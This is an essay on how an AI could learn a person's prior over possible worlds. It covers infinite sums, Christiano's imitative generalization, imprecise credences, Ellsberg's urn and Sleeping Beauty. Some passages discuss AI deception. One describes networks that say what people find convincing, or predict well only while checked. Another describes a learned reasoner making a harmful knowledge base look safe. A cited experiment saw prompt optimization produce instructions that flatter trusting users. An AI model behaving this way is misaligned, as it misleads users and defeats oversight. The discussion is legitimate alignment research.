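*PSA*, a 2026 essay, proposes that an agent may not need weights at all. It finds Garrabrant's kind of answer poorly motivated, because what is probable should not depend entirely on what people want, and it objects to simplicity priors because of the choice of machine and the obelisks. It suggests counting each possible reality once and adding up everything that matters across all of them. Normally this fails because the total is infinite, so adding one more good thing doesn't change it.

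The essay relies on *Evaluating the Infinite*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), which uses the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinite and infinitely small ones. Ord represents an infinite sum by the sequence of its running totals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the running totals 1, 2, 3, …, and he calls this number ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω, and 0 + 1 + 1 + … is ω − 1, so losing a single unit makes an infinite total smaller. The method also removes Dai's arithmetical objection to equal weights, since ω weights of 1/ω each add up to 1.

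But a running total depends on the order of the terms. Suppose an action does one unit of good in each of infinitely many worlds and one unit of harm in each of infinitely many others. Each row below includes every one of these worlds exactly once.

| Order, repeated forever | Running totals | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| One good, one bad | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1 or 0 |
| Two good, one bad | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, … | about ω/3 |
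| One good, two bad | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, … | about −ω/3 |

The same action can be infinitely good or infinitely bad depending on the order in which its possible outcomes are added up. Ord reports that order also matters in his own theory. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8 and so on. Adding the contributions by number of coin tosses gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω. Adding them by size of prize (1, 2, 3, 4 and so on) includes zeros for prizes that nobody can win, and gives roughly the logarithm of ω to base 2, which is infinitely smaller.

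The first row of the table has a different problem. Its sum is 1 or 0 depending on whether the odd or the even positions in the sequence count as decisive. Hyperreal numbers need a rule for this, called an ultrafilter, and Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) notes that nothing determines which one to use. Ord therefore asserts only what holds under every ultrafilter, which here is that the sum is 0 or 1. This loses little, since a single unit hardly matters beside ω, but it doesn't help choose between the rows.

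A more sophisticated number system would not remove the dependence on order. Ord cites a proof by Luc Lauwers that no method can both count every gain as an improvement when nobody loses and give the same answer however one rearranges infinitely many terms. Ord accepts this for a stream of benefits over time, because moments come in a natural order. Space is harder because physics gives no special point to start counting from, and he says he can't see how to apply the method at all to a collection of people with no natural order. A collection of all possible worlds seems to have the same problem.

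*PSA* admits the difficulty. It also admits that its approach doesn't explain why we should not expect to be Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of scattered matter and may vastly outnumber ordinary brains in an endless universe. It suggests that the only principled order may be the one in which a universal machine would list the worlds. Simple worlds might then recur so often in the sum that the result is again something like the universal prior, perhaps including its obelisks, and the designers would again have to choose the machine.

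## Training an AI to use a human prior

A neural network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize one way and not another, works like a prior, though nobody who trains the network writes one down. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, and the inductive bias determines which one the network learns.

Beth Barnes gives an example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. A network learns dog breeds from labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow. One rule that fits the photos is that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves. Another is that a photo with a lot of white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. The rules give different answers for a husky on grass. People find the first rule far more plausible, but a network's architecture probably doesn't favour it.

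In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano calls the prior of a neural network "somewhat strange" because it depends on the details of training. The network may end up with the rule that has the smallest weights, the one training finds most easily, or the one that still works when parts of the network are randomly switched off. He thinks none of these is close to what a person would ideally believe after studying the same data.

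Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a network generalizes after learning to predict planets' positions. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on examples of gravitational force and looked for the formula that best fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. In three of them, the force didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. The experiment shows that a network can predict its training data almost perfectly and still have an inductive bias that no physicist would endorse. It doesn't show that large language models generalize as badly, because this network had learned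 only about orbits.

### Why a strange prior might be dangerous

In a companion essay, Christiano gave two reasons to doubt the objection that this is only a problem of efficiency. On this view, a network with a poor prior just needs more data, and neither safe nor unsafe AI systems would have an advantage because both would be neural networks.

People can't check the answers to some questions. A system trained on questions they can check may learn to report what is true or what people will find convincing. Both can score equally well in training, and the second may be simpler to learn. An AI that looks after people needs true answers to some uncheckable questions, such as whether a plan will cause harm that nobody notices. An AI with a simpler goal may never need them, so the network's prior could put the safer AI at a disadvantage.

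The second is that a system with a poor prior may do best by learning a better one and reasoning with that. Christiano imagines a programming language in which programmers have to write every character ten times. A program that takes 100 characters in a sensible language would take 1,000 in this one. But if an interpreter for the sensible language takes 20 characters, the programmer can write the interpreter in 200 and add the original 100-character program, for a total of 300. The shortest explanation of the data then contains another language, with its own prior.

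An interpreter is harmless, but Christiano expected the simplest good priors to belong to reasoners with goals, as in his argument about imitators in the universal prior. Such a reasoner might predict well only while someone was checking. He was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice. He preferred to solve them by giving the system a prior good enough that no reasoner inside it could predictably do better.

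### Finding what a person would conclude

Christiano points out that if there are only a few past cases to learn from, a person can study them all and then make forecasts. If there are too many new questions for one person to answer, the designers can pay for human forecasts on a random sample and train a network to imitate them on the rest. The person generalizes from past to future, and the network only has to handle more questions of the kind it has already seen.

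This stops working when the past data contain billions of examples. Christiano's solution is to search for a body of background knowledge, *z*, that a person can take as given when answering each question. It might include methods for extrapolating trends and estimates of important quantities. The search looks for the *z* that maximizes

log Prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where *x* is a question in the past data and *y* is its known answer. Prior(*z*) is how probable a person finds *z* before seeing the data. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability the person would give to the known answer, assuming *z* is true. The sum covers every past question, but the person only ever has to consider one at a time. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, since nobody could make them for every candidate.

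The formula follows from Bayes's rule. If the answers are independent once *z* is given, the probability of *z* after seeing the data is

P(*z* | data) = Prior(*z*) × Π P(*y* | *x*, *z*) / P(data).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. P(data) is the same for every *z*, so it doesn't affect which *z* scores highest. The search therefore finds the *z* that the person would consider most probable after updating on all the data.

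In the husky example, *z* is a set of instructions for labelling photos. Suppose two candidate sets differ only in how they describe huskies, and a person following either one would give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 training photos.

| | "Looks like a wolf" | "White pixels at the bottom" |
|---|---|---|
| Person's prior for the instructions | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
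| Natural logarithm of the prior | −4.6 | −13.8 |
| Sum over 1,000 photos | −105.4 | −105.4 |
| Total score | −110.0 | −119.2 |
| Label for a husky on grass | Husky | Some other breed |

The two sets of instructions fit the photos equally well, so the first stays 10,000 times as probable as the second, as in the person's prior. But the data could outweigh the prior. If the second set, the white-pixel instructions, gave each correct label a probability of 0.95, it would gain about 0.054 in natural-log probability on the first with each photo and become the more probable set after 171 photos.

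In Barnes's description, people also judge some of the new candidates the search reaches, so that the networks imitating them don't have to extrapolate. When the search ends, people label a random sample of the new photos using the winning instructions, and another network learns to label the rest as they would. Because the labels come from people following the instructions, this gives a stronger guarantee than asking an ordinary classifier to explain itself. The classifier might offer a sensible explanation and still use the white pixels.

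Christiano also wants *z* to express uncertainty. For example, *z* might include the estimate that each infected person passes a disease on to between two and three others, with every value in that range equally likely. The first term of the score then becomes a penalty for how far the probabilities in *z* depart from the person's prior. Barnes notes that with this change, the result is the same as a full Bayesian update.

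In a discussion under his essay, Christiano compared the person to the programming language of a universal prior, and *z* to the program. The person replaces the language that designers would otherwise have to choose, and a hypothesis gets a high weight if people find it plausible.

### What the networks still contribute

One of Christiano's readers asked whether the strange prior returns at the last step, where a network learns to predict what people would say. Christiano answered that the network's predictions are fine when its training questions are a random sample of the questions it will face. Another reader pointed out that two networks with different architectures would still disagree about some photos, so the generalization can't come entirely from people. Christiano had meant only generalization from one kind of data to another, and he accepted that the remaining errors need a separate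 solution.

Rare errors could matter a great deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader, imagined a network that is trained on *N* answers, then answers 10*N* more questions, with a 1/(10*N*) chance of giving a catastrophic answer to each question. If *N* is 10,000, there is about a 10% chance of a catastrophic answer during training and about a 63% chance of one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average performance, but he thought it still helped, because without the knowledge in *z*, people couldn't tell which answers were bad and so couldn't train the network to avoid them.

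If ordinary training might produce a reasoner with its own goals, that reasoner could influence which *z* the search finds and make a harmful one look safe. The reader who raised this worry saw only two ways to avoid it. The search might be too limited to deceive people this way, or people might understand *z* well enough to notice the deception.

### When nobody can read all of z

A few pages of advice won't contain everything a large network learns from billions of examples. So that *z* could compete with such a network, Christiano proposed letting it grow to the size of a library, or even to trillions of words that another network would generate on request. People would judge *z* with help from AI systems. In debate, for example, two systems argue about what *z* implies for a question and quote the relevant passages, and a person decides which is right.

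He later became less optimistic about compressing so much text, and expected that *z* would have to look a lot like the weights of a neural network. He admitted that finding a version of *z* people could reason with seemed very hard, and perhaps only restated the original problem.

Barnes considers making *z* a network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A person could then rely on parts of the network without understanding every calculation. Her example is a blind person who has to label photos. Written instructions would have to explain how to find an ear from individual pixel values, but someone who knows that the ear, tail and fur detectors are active can work out the label.

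The notes also have to be true. If a note calls the snow detector a husky detector, the labels on the training photos will be just as accurate. The person's prior is supposed to catch the mistake, because a husky detector is unlikely to respond without any signal from the ears, tail or coat. This works only if the person understands enough of the network to notice.

### The plausibility of a whole library

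Even if people can judge each statement in *z*, the method still needs the probability that they are all true. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher then at DeepMind, explains why this is difficult in *Learning the smooth prior*, which he wrote in 2021 and published with Evan Hubinger.

Suppose *z* contains four sentences that say in slightly different words that huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like, and a fifth that says tomatoes are usually red. Each has a probability of 0.9. The husky sentences are true or false together, so the probability of all five is about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Treating all five as independent would give 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For a thousand paraphrases of the husky sentence alone, the correct probability would be about 0.9, but the independent calculation would give about 10⁻⁴⁶.

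Grouping similar sentences won't solve this if a network generates them. The network can usually produce a series of sentences that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes, so there is no clear place to divide the groups. Irving hoped it might be possible to calculate the probability of the whole from those of small sets of statements, but he didn't know how to state the necessary assumption precisely.

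The probabilities that pairs of statements are true don't determine the probability that all the statements are true. For example, someone tosses two fair coins and considers three statements: the first coin landed heads, the second landed heads, and the coins match. Any two of these are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the third statement is instead that the coins differ, every pair still has a probability of 1/4, but the three can't all be true.

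Rohin Shah suggested debate. If two AI systems disagree about the probability of *z*, they can repeatedly split *z* in half until they disagree about a single sentence. Shah accepted that a person couldn't immediately judge that sentence given everything else in *z*, but he thought further debate could settle it. Irving replied that he didn't know what such a debate would look like or whether a person could check it. Comparing two candidates, as Christiano suggests, has the same difficulty when they differ by one sentence in a very large text. Irving added that it is hard to get well-calibrated probabilities from people even for one statement, and that he wasn't sure the method would work.

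Debate could also miss inconsistencies between separate conversations. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. An AI could recommend both policies to different people without contradicting itself in either conversation. A method that estimated the probability of *z* as a whole would have to find such conflicts. Hubinger suggests letting debaters cite what the other system would have said on a different question.

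### Experiments on readable knowledge and on priors

Caleb Biddulph and colleagues ran the closest experiment to Christiano's proposal in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). They had one language model repeatedly rewrite another's instructions to earn more reward, instead of changing the second model's weights, so most of what the system learned was in plain English. They used three tasks whose scoring encouraged bad behaviour. In one, the model earned more reward by agreeing with the mistaken ideas of trusting users. The resulting instructions explicitly told it to confirm the suspicions of users who followed advice without checking, and to debunk those of users who consulted professionals.

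The researchers could delete such instructions and keep the useful ones, though leftover phrases sometimes still caused some of the bad behaviour. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary training. A commenter likened the work to imitative generalization and knew of no experiments on imitative generalization itself. The comparison fits only one of the two terms in Christiano's score, because the search rewarded instructions for being useful but didn't use people's judgments of plausibility.

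Other researchers have tried to measure the priors that language models already have. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) adapts a method from psychology. For example, the experimenter tells GPT-4 that a coin landed heads 7 times out of 10 and asks how often it would land heads in the long run. The experimenter then simulates ten new tosses at that rate, shows GPT-4 the result and asks again. If the model updates by Bayes's rule and draws its answers at random from its updated beliefs, the effect of the first tosses fades over repeated rounds and the answers come to follow its prior.

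If the model always gives its single best answer, its answers may settle somewhere different than if it answered randomly. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines this difference. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a way to test whether the prior a language model states is the one it uses when predicting from examples.

*Large Language Bayes* (2025) reverses Christiano's arrangement by using a language model's prior in place of a person's. A user describes a problem in ordinary words, and the language model writes many candidate statistical models of it. The method then conditions on the data and combines the candidates' predictions. The language model's tendency to suggest some candidates more often than others serves as the prior.

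Designers can also change a model's inductive bias through its training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the text about AI in their training data. They asked the models to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in several thousand situations. The standard model chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of added stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9%. On questions from sources that the added text didn't cover, it fell from 40% to 6%.

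The difference shrank but remained after the further training that turns a model into an assistant. When prompted to behave well, the model with the added text made unsafe choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model. Stories about AI behaving badly had a smaller and less consistent effect. Before the further training, they raised the rate of unsafe choices from 45% to 51%, but afterwards the model trained on them did better than the standard one.

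The experiment used multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to what a system does when it can act. Tice and colleagues use "alignment prior" in a special sense, to mean a model's tendency to behave well or badly when it plays a given character. Their experiment shows that designers can shape how a model generalizes without asking anyone how plausible a hypothesis is, but it doesn't show how to make the model's weights on possible worlds match a person's.

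### Plausibility and concern

Christiano's method would pass on people's judgments of plausibility. These matter most where data can't settle a question, as with the woman who spares the insects on her balcony. Suppose she assigns a 0.2 probability to insects suffering. A *z* that includes their suffering and one that excludes it predict the past data equally well, so the odds between them stay at 1 to 4 however much data there is.

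The form of *z* affects what the AI does. If *z* can contain only definite statements, the search will select the statement that insects don't suffer, and the AI will spray them. If *z* can express uncertainty, it will keep her 0.2 probability that they suffer. Since she gives their suffering a weight of 6, sparing them has an expected value of 1.2 to her, which exceeds the inconvenience of 1, and the AI will leave them alone.

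The method doesn't supply her utility of 6. If the designers inferred her values from her behaviour in a separate step, they might have settled on the other explanation, in which her belief is 0.6 and her utility is 2. Combining her real belief with the wrong utility gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the AI sprays. An accurate human prior therefore helps only if the AI combines it with utilities from the same explanation of the person's behaviour.

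On the ordinary view of probability, this approach rightly has people report what they believe while the AI learns what they want by other means. On Dai's caring interpretation, the designers need to know how much people care about each world, and they may not learn this by asking how plausible each world is. Garrabrant, who thinks all mathematically possible worlds exist equally, might answer with the weights he uses to make decisions, which would give the AI his caring measure. Someone else might find a lawless world very improbable but still care about its inhabitants as much as about anyone else. Her answers would give the AI a low weight for that world, so the designers would have to include her concern in the utility function.

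## Whether a person has definite weights to pass on

In Christiano's method, people report how plausible they find a body of knowledge, and policy alignment scores an AI's actions using a person's own probabilities. Both assume that people have definite weights for the AI to learn. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a set of bets in which many people choose as if they had no such weights.

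### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the four possible bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| III | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| IV | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose I over II because they know that 30 balls are red, while the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60. Many choose IV over III because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's probabilities for the three colours. Preferring I to II requires *r* > *b*. Preferring IV to III requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*. No probabilities satisfy both conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out.

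Reading the weights as a measure of caring doesn't remove the contradiction. Suppose the prize is worth more to someone when the ball is one colour than when it is another, as money is worth more to Mr. Smith if his wife lives. Each weight is then the probability of a colour multiplied by the value of the prize for that colour, and the two choices place the same contradictory conditions on these products. So even the combined weights don't exist for someone who makes Ellsberg's choices. This is a problem for policy alignment, which works for both descriptions of the traveller at the fork because it never has to separate belief from concern.

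It is uncertain how many people that includes. The pattern has appeared in many experiments, though some suggest that it is rarer than researchers usually assume. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein also offer an explanation in which people have ordinary priors. In daily life, someone who offers a bet may know more than the other person or be able to influence the odds. A person who brings this suspicion to the experiment has a definite prior, partly about the experimenter, and will expect few black balls when offered II and few yellow ones when offered III.

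### Several priors for one person

Many philosophers would describe Ellsberg's chooser as having an imprecise credence, which is a set of probability functions rather than a single one. Every function in her set gives red a probability of 1/3. The probability of black varies between functions, from 0 to 2/3, and yellow gets the remainder. Each function is an ordinary prior, and when she learns something, she updates every function in the set.

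The set doesn't determine her choice, since I has the better chance of winning under some members and II under others. One possible rule is to judge each bet by the lowest chance of winning that any member gives it. Those chances are 1/3 for I, 0 for II, 1/3 for III and 2/3 for IV, so she takes I and IV.

The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished a person who has an exact prior but can't report it accurately from a person who has no exact prior. Katie Steele noted that only the second kind of person could rationally make Ellsberg's choices. A rational person of the first kind would choose as their prior recommends, and no prior recommends both I and IV.

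Another philosopher, Mark Kaplan, offers a test without an urn, which distinguishes being indifferent between two things from being undecided. If a woman is indifferent between two jobs, an extra $10 a year for one of them should make her prefer it. If she is undecided, she may be just as unsure after the raise. A single prior and a single utility function can't represent that kind of indecision, though they can represent indifference.

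Even someone who gives a definite answer to every question she considers may not have definite weights on possible worlds. Suppose she gives one claim a probability of 0.6 and another 0.7, and has no opinion about how they are connected. The probability that both are true could then be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. A possible world settles every question, so its weight depends on a great many such connections, most of which she has never thought about.

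Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities. He admits that this seems wrong in some cases. In his example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The evidence doesn't seem to fix the chance that the next object will be toothpaste, and a range such as 10% to 80% looks more reasonable than any single number.

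Elga then offers two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't. Bet B wins $15 if it is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever comes out of the bag. If a person gives toothpaste a single probability *p*, A is worth 15 − 25*p* and B is worth 25*p* − 10. A is worth taking if *p* is below 0.6, and B if *p* is above 0.4, so a person with one prior always takes at least one of them. If the person instead has the range from 10% to 80%, A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and B between −$7.50 and $10. Someone who judges each bet separately by its lowest value refuses both and gives up a guaranteed $5.

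She could avoid this by always using the middle of her range, 45%. But she would then value a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste at exactly $45, and Elga objects that this price is as suspiciously precise as a probability of 45%.

A better reply is to judge whole plans instead of single bets, as an updateless agent would. Taking both bets is worth at least $5, while refusing both is worth nothing and taking only one risks a loss, so even the worst-case rule then recommends taking both. Chandler also disputes Elga's argument in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is one of several critics who identified a rule for imprecise credences that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged the point in an erratum. The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Steele reply that this rule gives strange advice in other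 cases, and defend rules that permit refusing both.

Elga's thesis is about perfectly rational agents, and it allows two such agents with the same evidence to have different exact probabilities. So even if he is right, an actual person may have no exact probability for an AI to find, and an AI that needed one would have to choose it for her.

### Acting on a set of priors

Suppose the woman with the insects on her balcony will only say that the probability that they suffer is between 0.1 and 0.3, instead of exactly 0.2. She still gives their suffering a weight of 6, so sparing them is worth between 0.6 and 1.8 to her. The inconvenience of sparing them is 1, which falls inside that range, so an AI acting for her needs a further rule to decide whether to spare them.

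| Rule | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Spare them only if every prior favours it | Sprays |
| Spray only if every prior favours it | Spares them |
| Make the worst possible loss as small as possible (1.8 from spraying, 1 from sparing) | Spares them |
| Make the best possible result as good as possible (a loss of 0.6 from spraying, 1 from sparing) | Sprays |
| Use the middle of the range (0.2 × 6 = 1.2) | Spares them |

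If the inconvenience were 0.5, sparing the insects would be better under every prior, and if it were 2, spraying would be. The rules give different answers only when the inconvenience is between 0.6 and 1.8. Within that range, the designers' choice of rule has the same effect as giving her a definite prior, so they can't avoid the problem by storing a set of priors.

A set of priors that is too wide also prevents the AI from learning. Suppose the AI finds evidence that is 100 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A range of 0.01 to 0.99 for the claim's probability becomes about 0.50 to 0.9999. But a range that includes 0 and 1 stays the same width, because updating cannot change a probability of 0 or 1, and the other priors still yield every probability in between. Philosophers call this inertia. Designers can leave out the extreme priors, but then the set no longer represents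 complete ignorance. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* finds that the conflict between representing ignorance faithfully and making good decisions goes far beyond inertia.

Evidence can even make a set of priors less definite, as an example from Roger White shows. An AI knows nothing about a claim, so its probabilities for the claim run from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether the claim is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and paints over the coin's markings. Before the toss, every prior gives heads a probability of 1/2. The coin lands with the claim showing. It has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so the AI's probabilities for heads now also run from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had been showing.

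Before looking at the coin, an AI that accepts only bets that are favorable under every prior in its set would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin came up heads. After looking, it would refuse, so it has a reason not to look even though the information is free. An agent with a single prior never has such a reason in an ordinary bet, because it expects to do at least as well with the information as without it. Bradley and Steele argue that part of this result also holds for agents with sets of priors.

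### Sleeping Beauty and the chocolate

Someone could empty Ellsberg's urn and count the black balls, but in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, the person already knows everything relevant about the experiment, and people still disagree about what probability she should assign. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should think the probability of heads is 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others say 1/3, because over many repetitions of the experiment, only a third of the wakings would follow heads.

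In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi tries to settle the question by asking how Beauty should bet. Suppose each time she wakes, she can accept a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. After heads she wins $2 once, and after tails she loses $1 twice, so on average she breaks even. These odds correspond to a probability of 1/3 for heads.

He then replaces the money with chocolate. At each waking, Beauty chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number generator gives a number below *p*. The generator draws a new number each time. Her probability of heads is the value of *p* at which she has no preference.

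Suppose eating the chocolate twice, and forgetting it both times, is twice as good as eating it once. Betting on heads gets her one piece half the time, which is worth 1/2. The generator gives her an average of *p* pieces after heads and 2*p* after tails, which is worth *p*/2 + 2*p*/2 = 3*p*/2. The two options are equally good when *p* is 1/3.

Now suppose that repeating an identical, forgotten pleasure adds nothing. After tails, all that matters is whether she gets at least one piece, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)². She has no preference when

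1/2 = *p*/2 + (1 − (1 − *p*)²)/2,

which simplifies to *p*² − 3*p* + 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If the second piece is worth half as much as the first, the same method gives about 0.354. Matolcsi's own intuition is that the second piece adds something but less than the first, so his rate would be somewhere between 1/3 and 0.382.

Beauty couldn't learn which rate to use by discovering anything about the coin, because the rate depends on how she values a repeated experience. This doesn't prove that probabilities are values, because the number of chocolates depends on the coin, so her bets have the same defect as Mr. Smith's. One of Matolcsi's readers objected that how likely something is and how one would bet on it are different concepts. But correcting for the value of the chocolate doesn't produce an agreed answer, since philosophers already disagreed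 about whether the answer is 1/2 or 1/3 in the version without chocolate.

Matolcsi looks for a prize whose value doesn't depend on the event, and suggests a happy planet that appears far away and affects nothing on Earth. With this prize, he thinks Beauty's rate is 1/3 again. The method also works for questions about rain or inflation. It fails for the probability that we live in a simulation, because the planet would have to appear either inside or outside the simulation, and people may value the two differently.

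### Weights on worlds and moments

For questions like these, Matolcsi proposes asking directly how much one cares about different worlds. He sets out the method in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* and calls it OSAC, for Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. It describes a person's concern as a collection of distributions, each of which spreads importance over possible worlds and over moments within them. Every distribution has a weight and a maximum score. An action's total score is

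Σ *wᵢUᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of a distribution and *Uᵢ*, which can't be more than 1, is how well things go according to that distribution.

One of his example distributions covers all of space and time, with a discount of 1% per billion years after the Big Bang. If it has a weight of 2%, filling the universe with joy would achieve 2% of everything he wants. Learning that there are a hundred times as many stars as he thought wouldn't raise that to 200%. For the same reason, the promise of an infinite reward can't make a religion with a weight of 1 in 20,000 dominate his decisions.

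Matolcsi tentatively puts a total weight of only about 0.1% on distributions that favour mathematically simple worlds, partly because of difficulties such as the obelisk race. Most of the rest goes to distributions based on human concepts, such as one that favours the most dramatic worlds, one that favours the moments that are already best, and one that favours the worst moments.

He still ends up acting much like someone with a simplicity prior, because he thinks he can do little for the other distributions. Everything around him falls with the same acceleration, and he has never seen a dragon, so he probably isn't in one of the most dramatic worlds. He might still affect such a world indirectly, for example if a god there recruits people from orderly worlds like ours. He gives stories of this kind a weight of 0.1% as well, and then cuts it to a quarter because they are so contrived. His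 influence through simple worlds is then 0.1%, and his influence through everything else is

99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4 ≈ 0.025%,

which is about 20% of the total. He lowers that share to 10% because our time seems unusually important for the future of simple worlds, but may not be for the others. He lowers it again to 1% because he has so little idea of what would help the others. In practice, he thinks he should perhaps call his grandparents a bit more often.

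Matolcsi says these numbers are "kind of made up", but that the 0.1% hardly matters because it appears in both parts of the calculation. If he used 1% in both places, the other distributions would still have about 20% of his influence, so an AI watching him couldn't tell whether his weight on simplicity was 0.1% or 1%. The result depends much more on his assumption that beings in other worlds value simple physics about as much as he does. When a reader asked why his weight and theirs should match, he answered that both depend on how odd it is to give simple physics special value.

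Other results depend heavily on the weights he picks. In one of his puzzles, two theories seem equally plausible at first. Theory A implies that life is possible in all of a million worlds, and theory B implies that it is possible in only one. One standard method for reasoning about observers gives B odds of about one in a million, because B implies so few observers. Matolcsi gives inhabited worlds in general a relative weight of 0.5, and gives inhabited worlds under A and inhabited worlds under B a separate weight of 0.05 each. B's share is then 0.05/0.6, or 8.3%, which he finds about right. If he had chosen 0.1 for each theory, B's share would have been 14%.

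He worries that he could adjust the weights in this way until every puzzle gave the answer he wanted. He suggests that other people apply his framework to new puzzles and see whether they reach the same conclusions. He expects they would if they thought deeply enough. Agreement would suggest that the framework does more than reproduce each person's first intuition.

He mostly plans to wait before settling on exact weights. He hopes for a "Long Reflection" once the world is safer, in which he could think, consult AI advisers he trusts, raise children, and trade with people whose intuitions are stronger than his on some subjects. Until then, he treats his present guesses as approximations and tries to keep his options open. He sees working out his prior as much like working out his moral values, though he says he is less sure of his weights than of what he wants for the people in each world.

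### Why not choose pleasant weights?

If people may choose their own weights, they could apparently choose ones that make life easy. The reader who asked Dai about a "wishful thinking" prior in 2009, in the discussion of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, raised this objection. He argued that there are infinitely many possible worlds in which everything happens to go as he wants, and asked why he should work hard for the sake of the difficult ones. There are also worlds where people succeed in proportion to how much of their skin they cover in red paint, and worlds where past regularities are a bad guide to the future. He found the preference for simple worlds alien to the human mind, and had accepted it only because he thought the real world was simple.

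Dai answered that the reader presumably cares about the difficult worlds too, and wants his decisions to make them better. Switching to a prior that makes everything turn out well would be like changing his utility function to give every outcome infinite utility. Wishful thinking doesn't show that people have a wishful prior either. Dai attributes it to evolution, which gave us brains that reward us for expecting good things, even when the expectation comes from bad reasoning. He asked about buying lottery tickets to suggest that the reader already cared more about simple worlds. The reader's belief that only a simple world is real might just be how that caring feels to him.

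The lottery question roughly measures a person's weights. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $1,000,000, and money is worth the same in every world. The ticket is worth buying if the worlds where it wins have more than a millionth of the total weight. Someone who consistently refuses gives those worlds less than that, so people's behaviour rules out very wishful priors.

Refusing the lottery ticket doesn't show that people care about simplicity. Matolcsi puts 99.9% of his weight elsewhere and could still refuse the ticket, as long as he gives little weight to worlds where it wins. His behaviour doesn't reveal how much he cares about the most dramatic world, because he knows of no easy action that would clearly do any good there. People's actions reveal their weights only for worlds they think they can affect.

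### Whether reflection can supply the weights

Dai's reply assumes that the reader already has a prior and is mistaken about what it is. If that is true of people in general, an AI should keep collecting their choices and statements until it can work out the weights. This is reasonable for rain and other familiar events, where the AI can ask in different ways and compare the answers. It is much less promising for Ellsberg's choosers, whose weights would have to satisfy contradictory conditions, and for cases where a person would behave the same way whether the weight was 0.1% or 1%.

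Matolcsi expects people to construct much of their prior by thinking about it. An AI could then use a provisional prior and wait for them to finish. But Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, warns that an imprecise probability may stay imprecise despite reflection if no new information arrives. The same is true of a utility that is imprecise because the person lacks experience. The woman won't learn from new information whether her insects suffer. A year of keeping bees, for instance, might still change how much she minds hurting them, but a different year might have changed it in another direction. If two equally careful periods of reflection would lead her to different weights, she doesn't yet have either set of weights. Having an AI reflect for her wouldn't remove this difficulty.

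The remaining possibility is that some weights stay indeterminate. This fits the evidence best for worlds that no observation can tell apart, because neither people's choices nor their considered opinions seem to single out one number. An AI can still learn from what people rule out. People who refuse lottery tickets have ruled out many priors, and the woman has ruled out every probability below 0.1 or above 0.3. Her AI can act without asking when sparing the insects would mean her giving up less than 0.6 or more than 1.8, and consult her in between. If further thought leads her to raise the bottom of her range to 0.18, sparing them is worth at least 1.08 to her, so the AI can leave them alone when that means giving up 1.

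## One AI serving people with different priors

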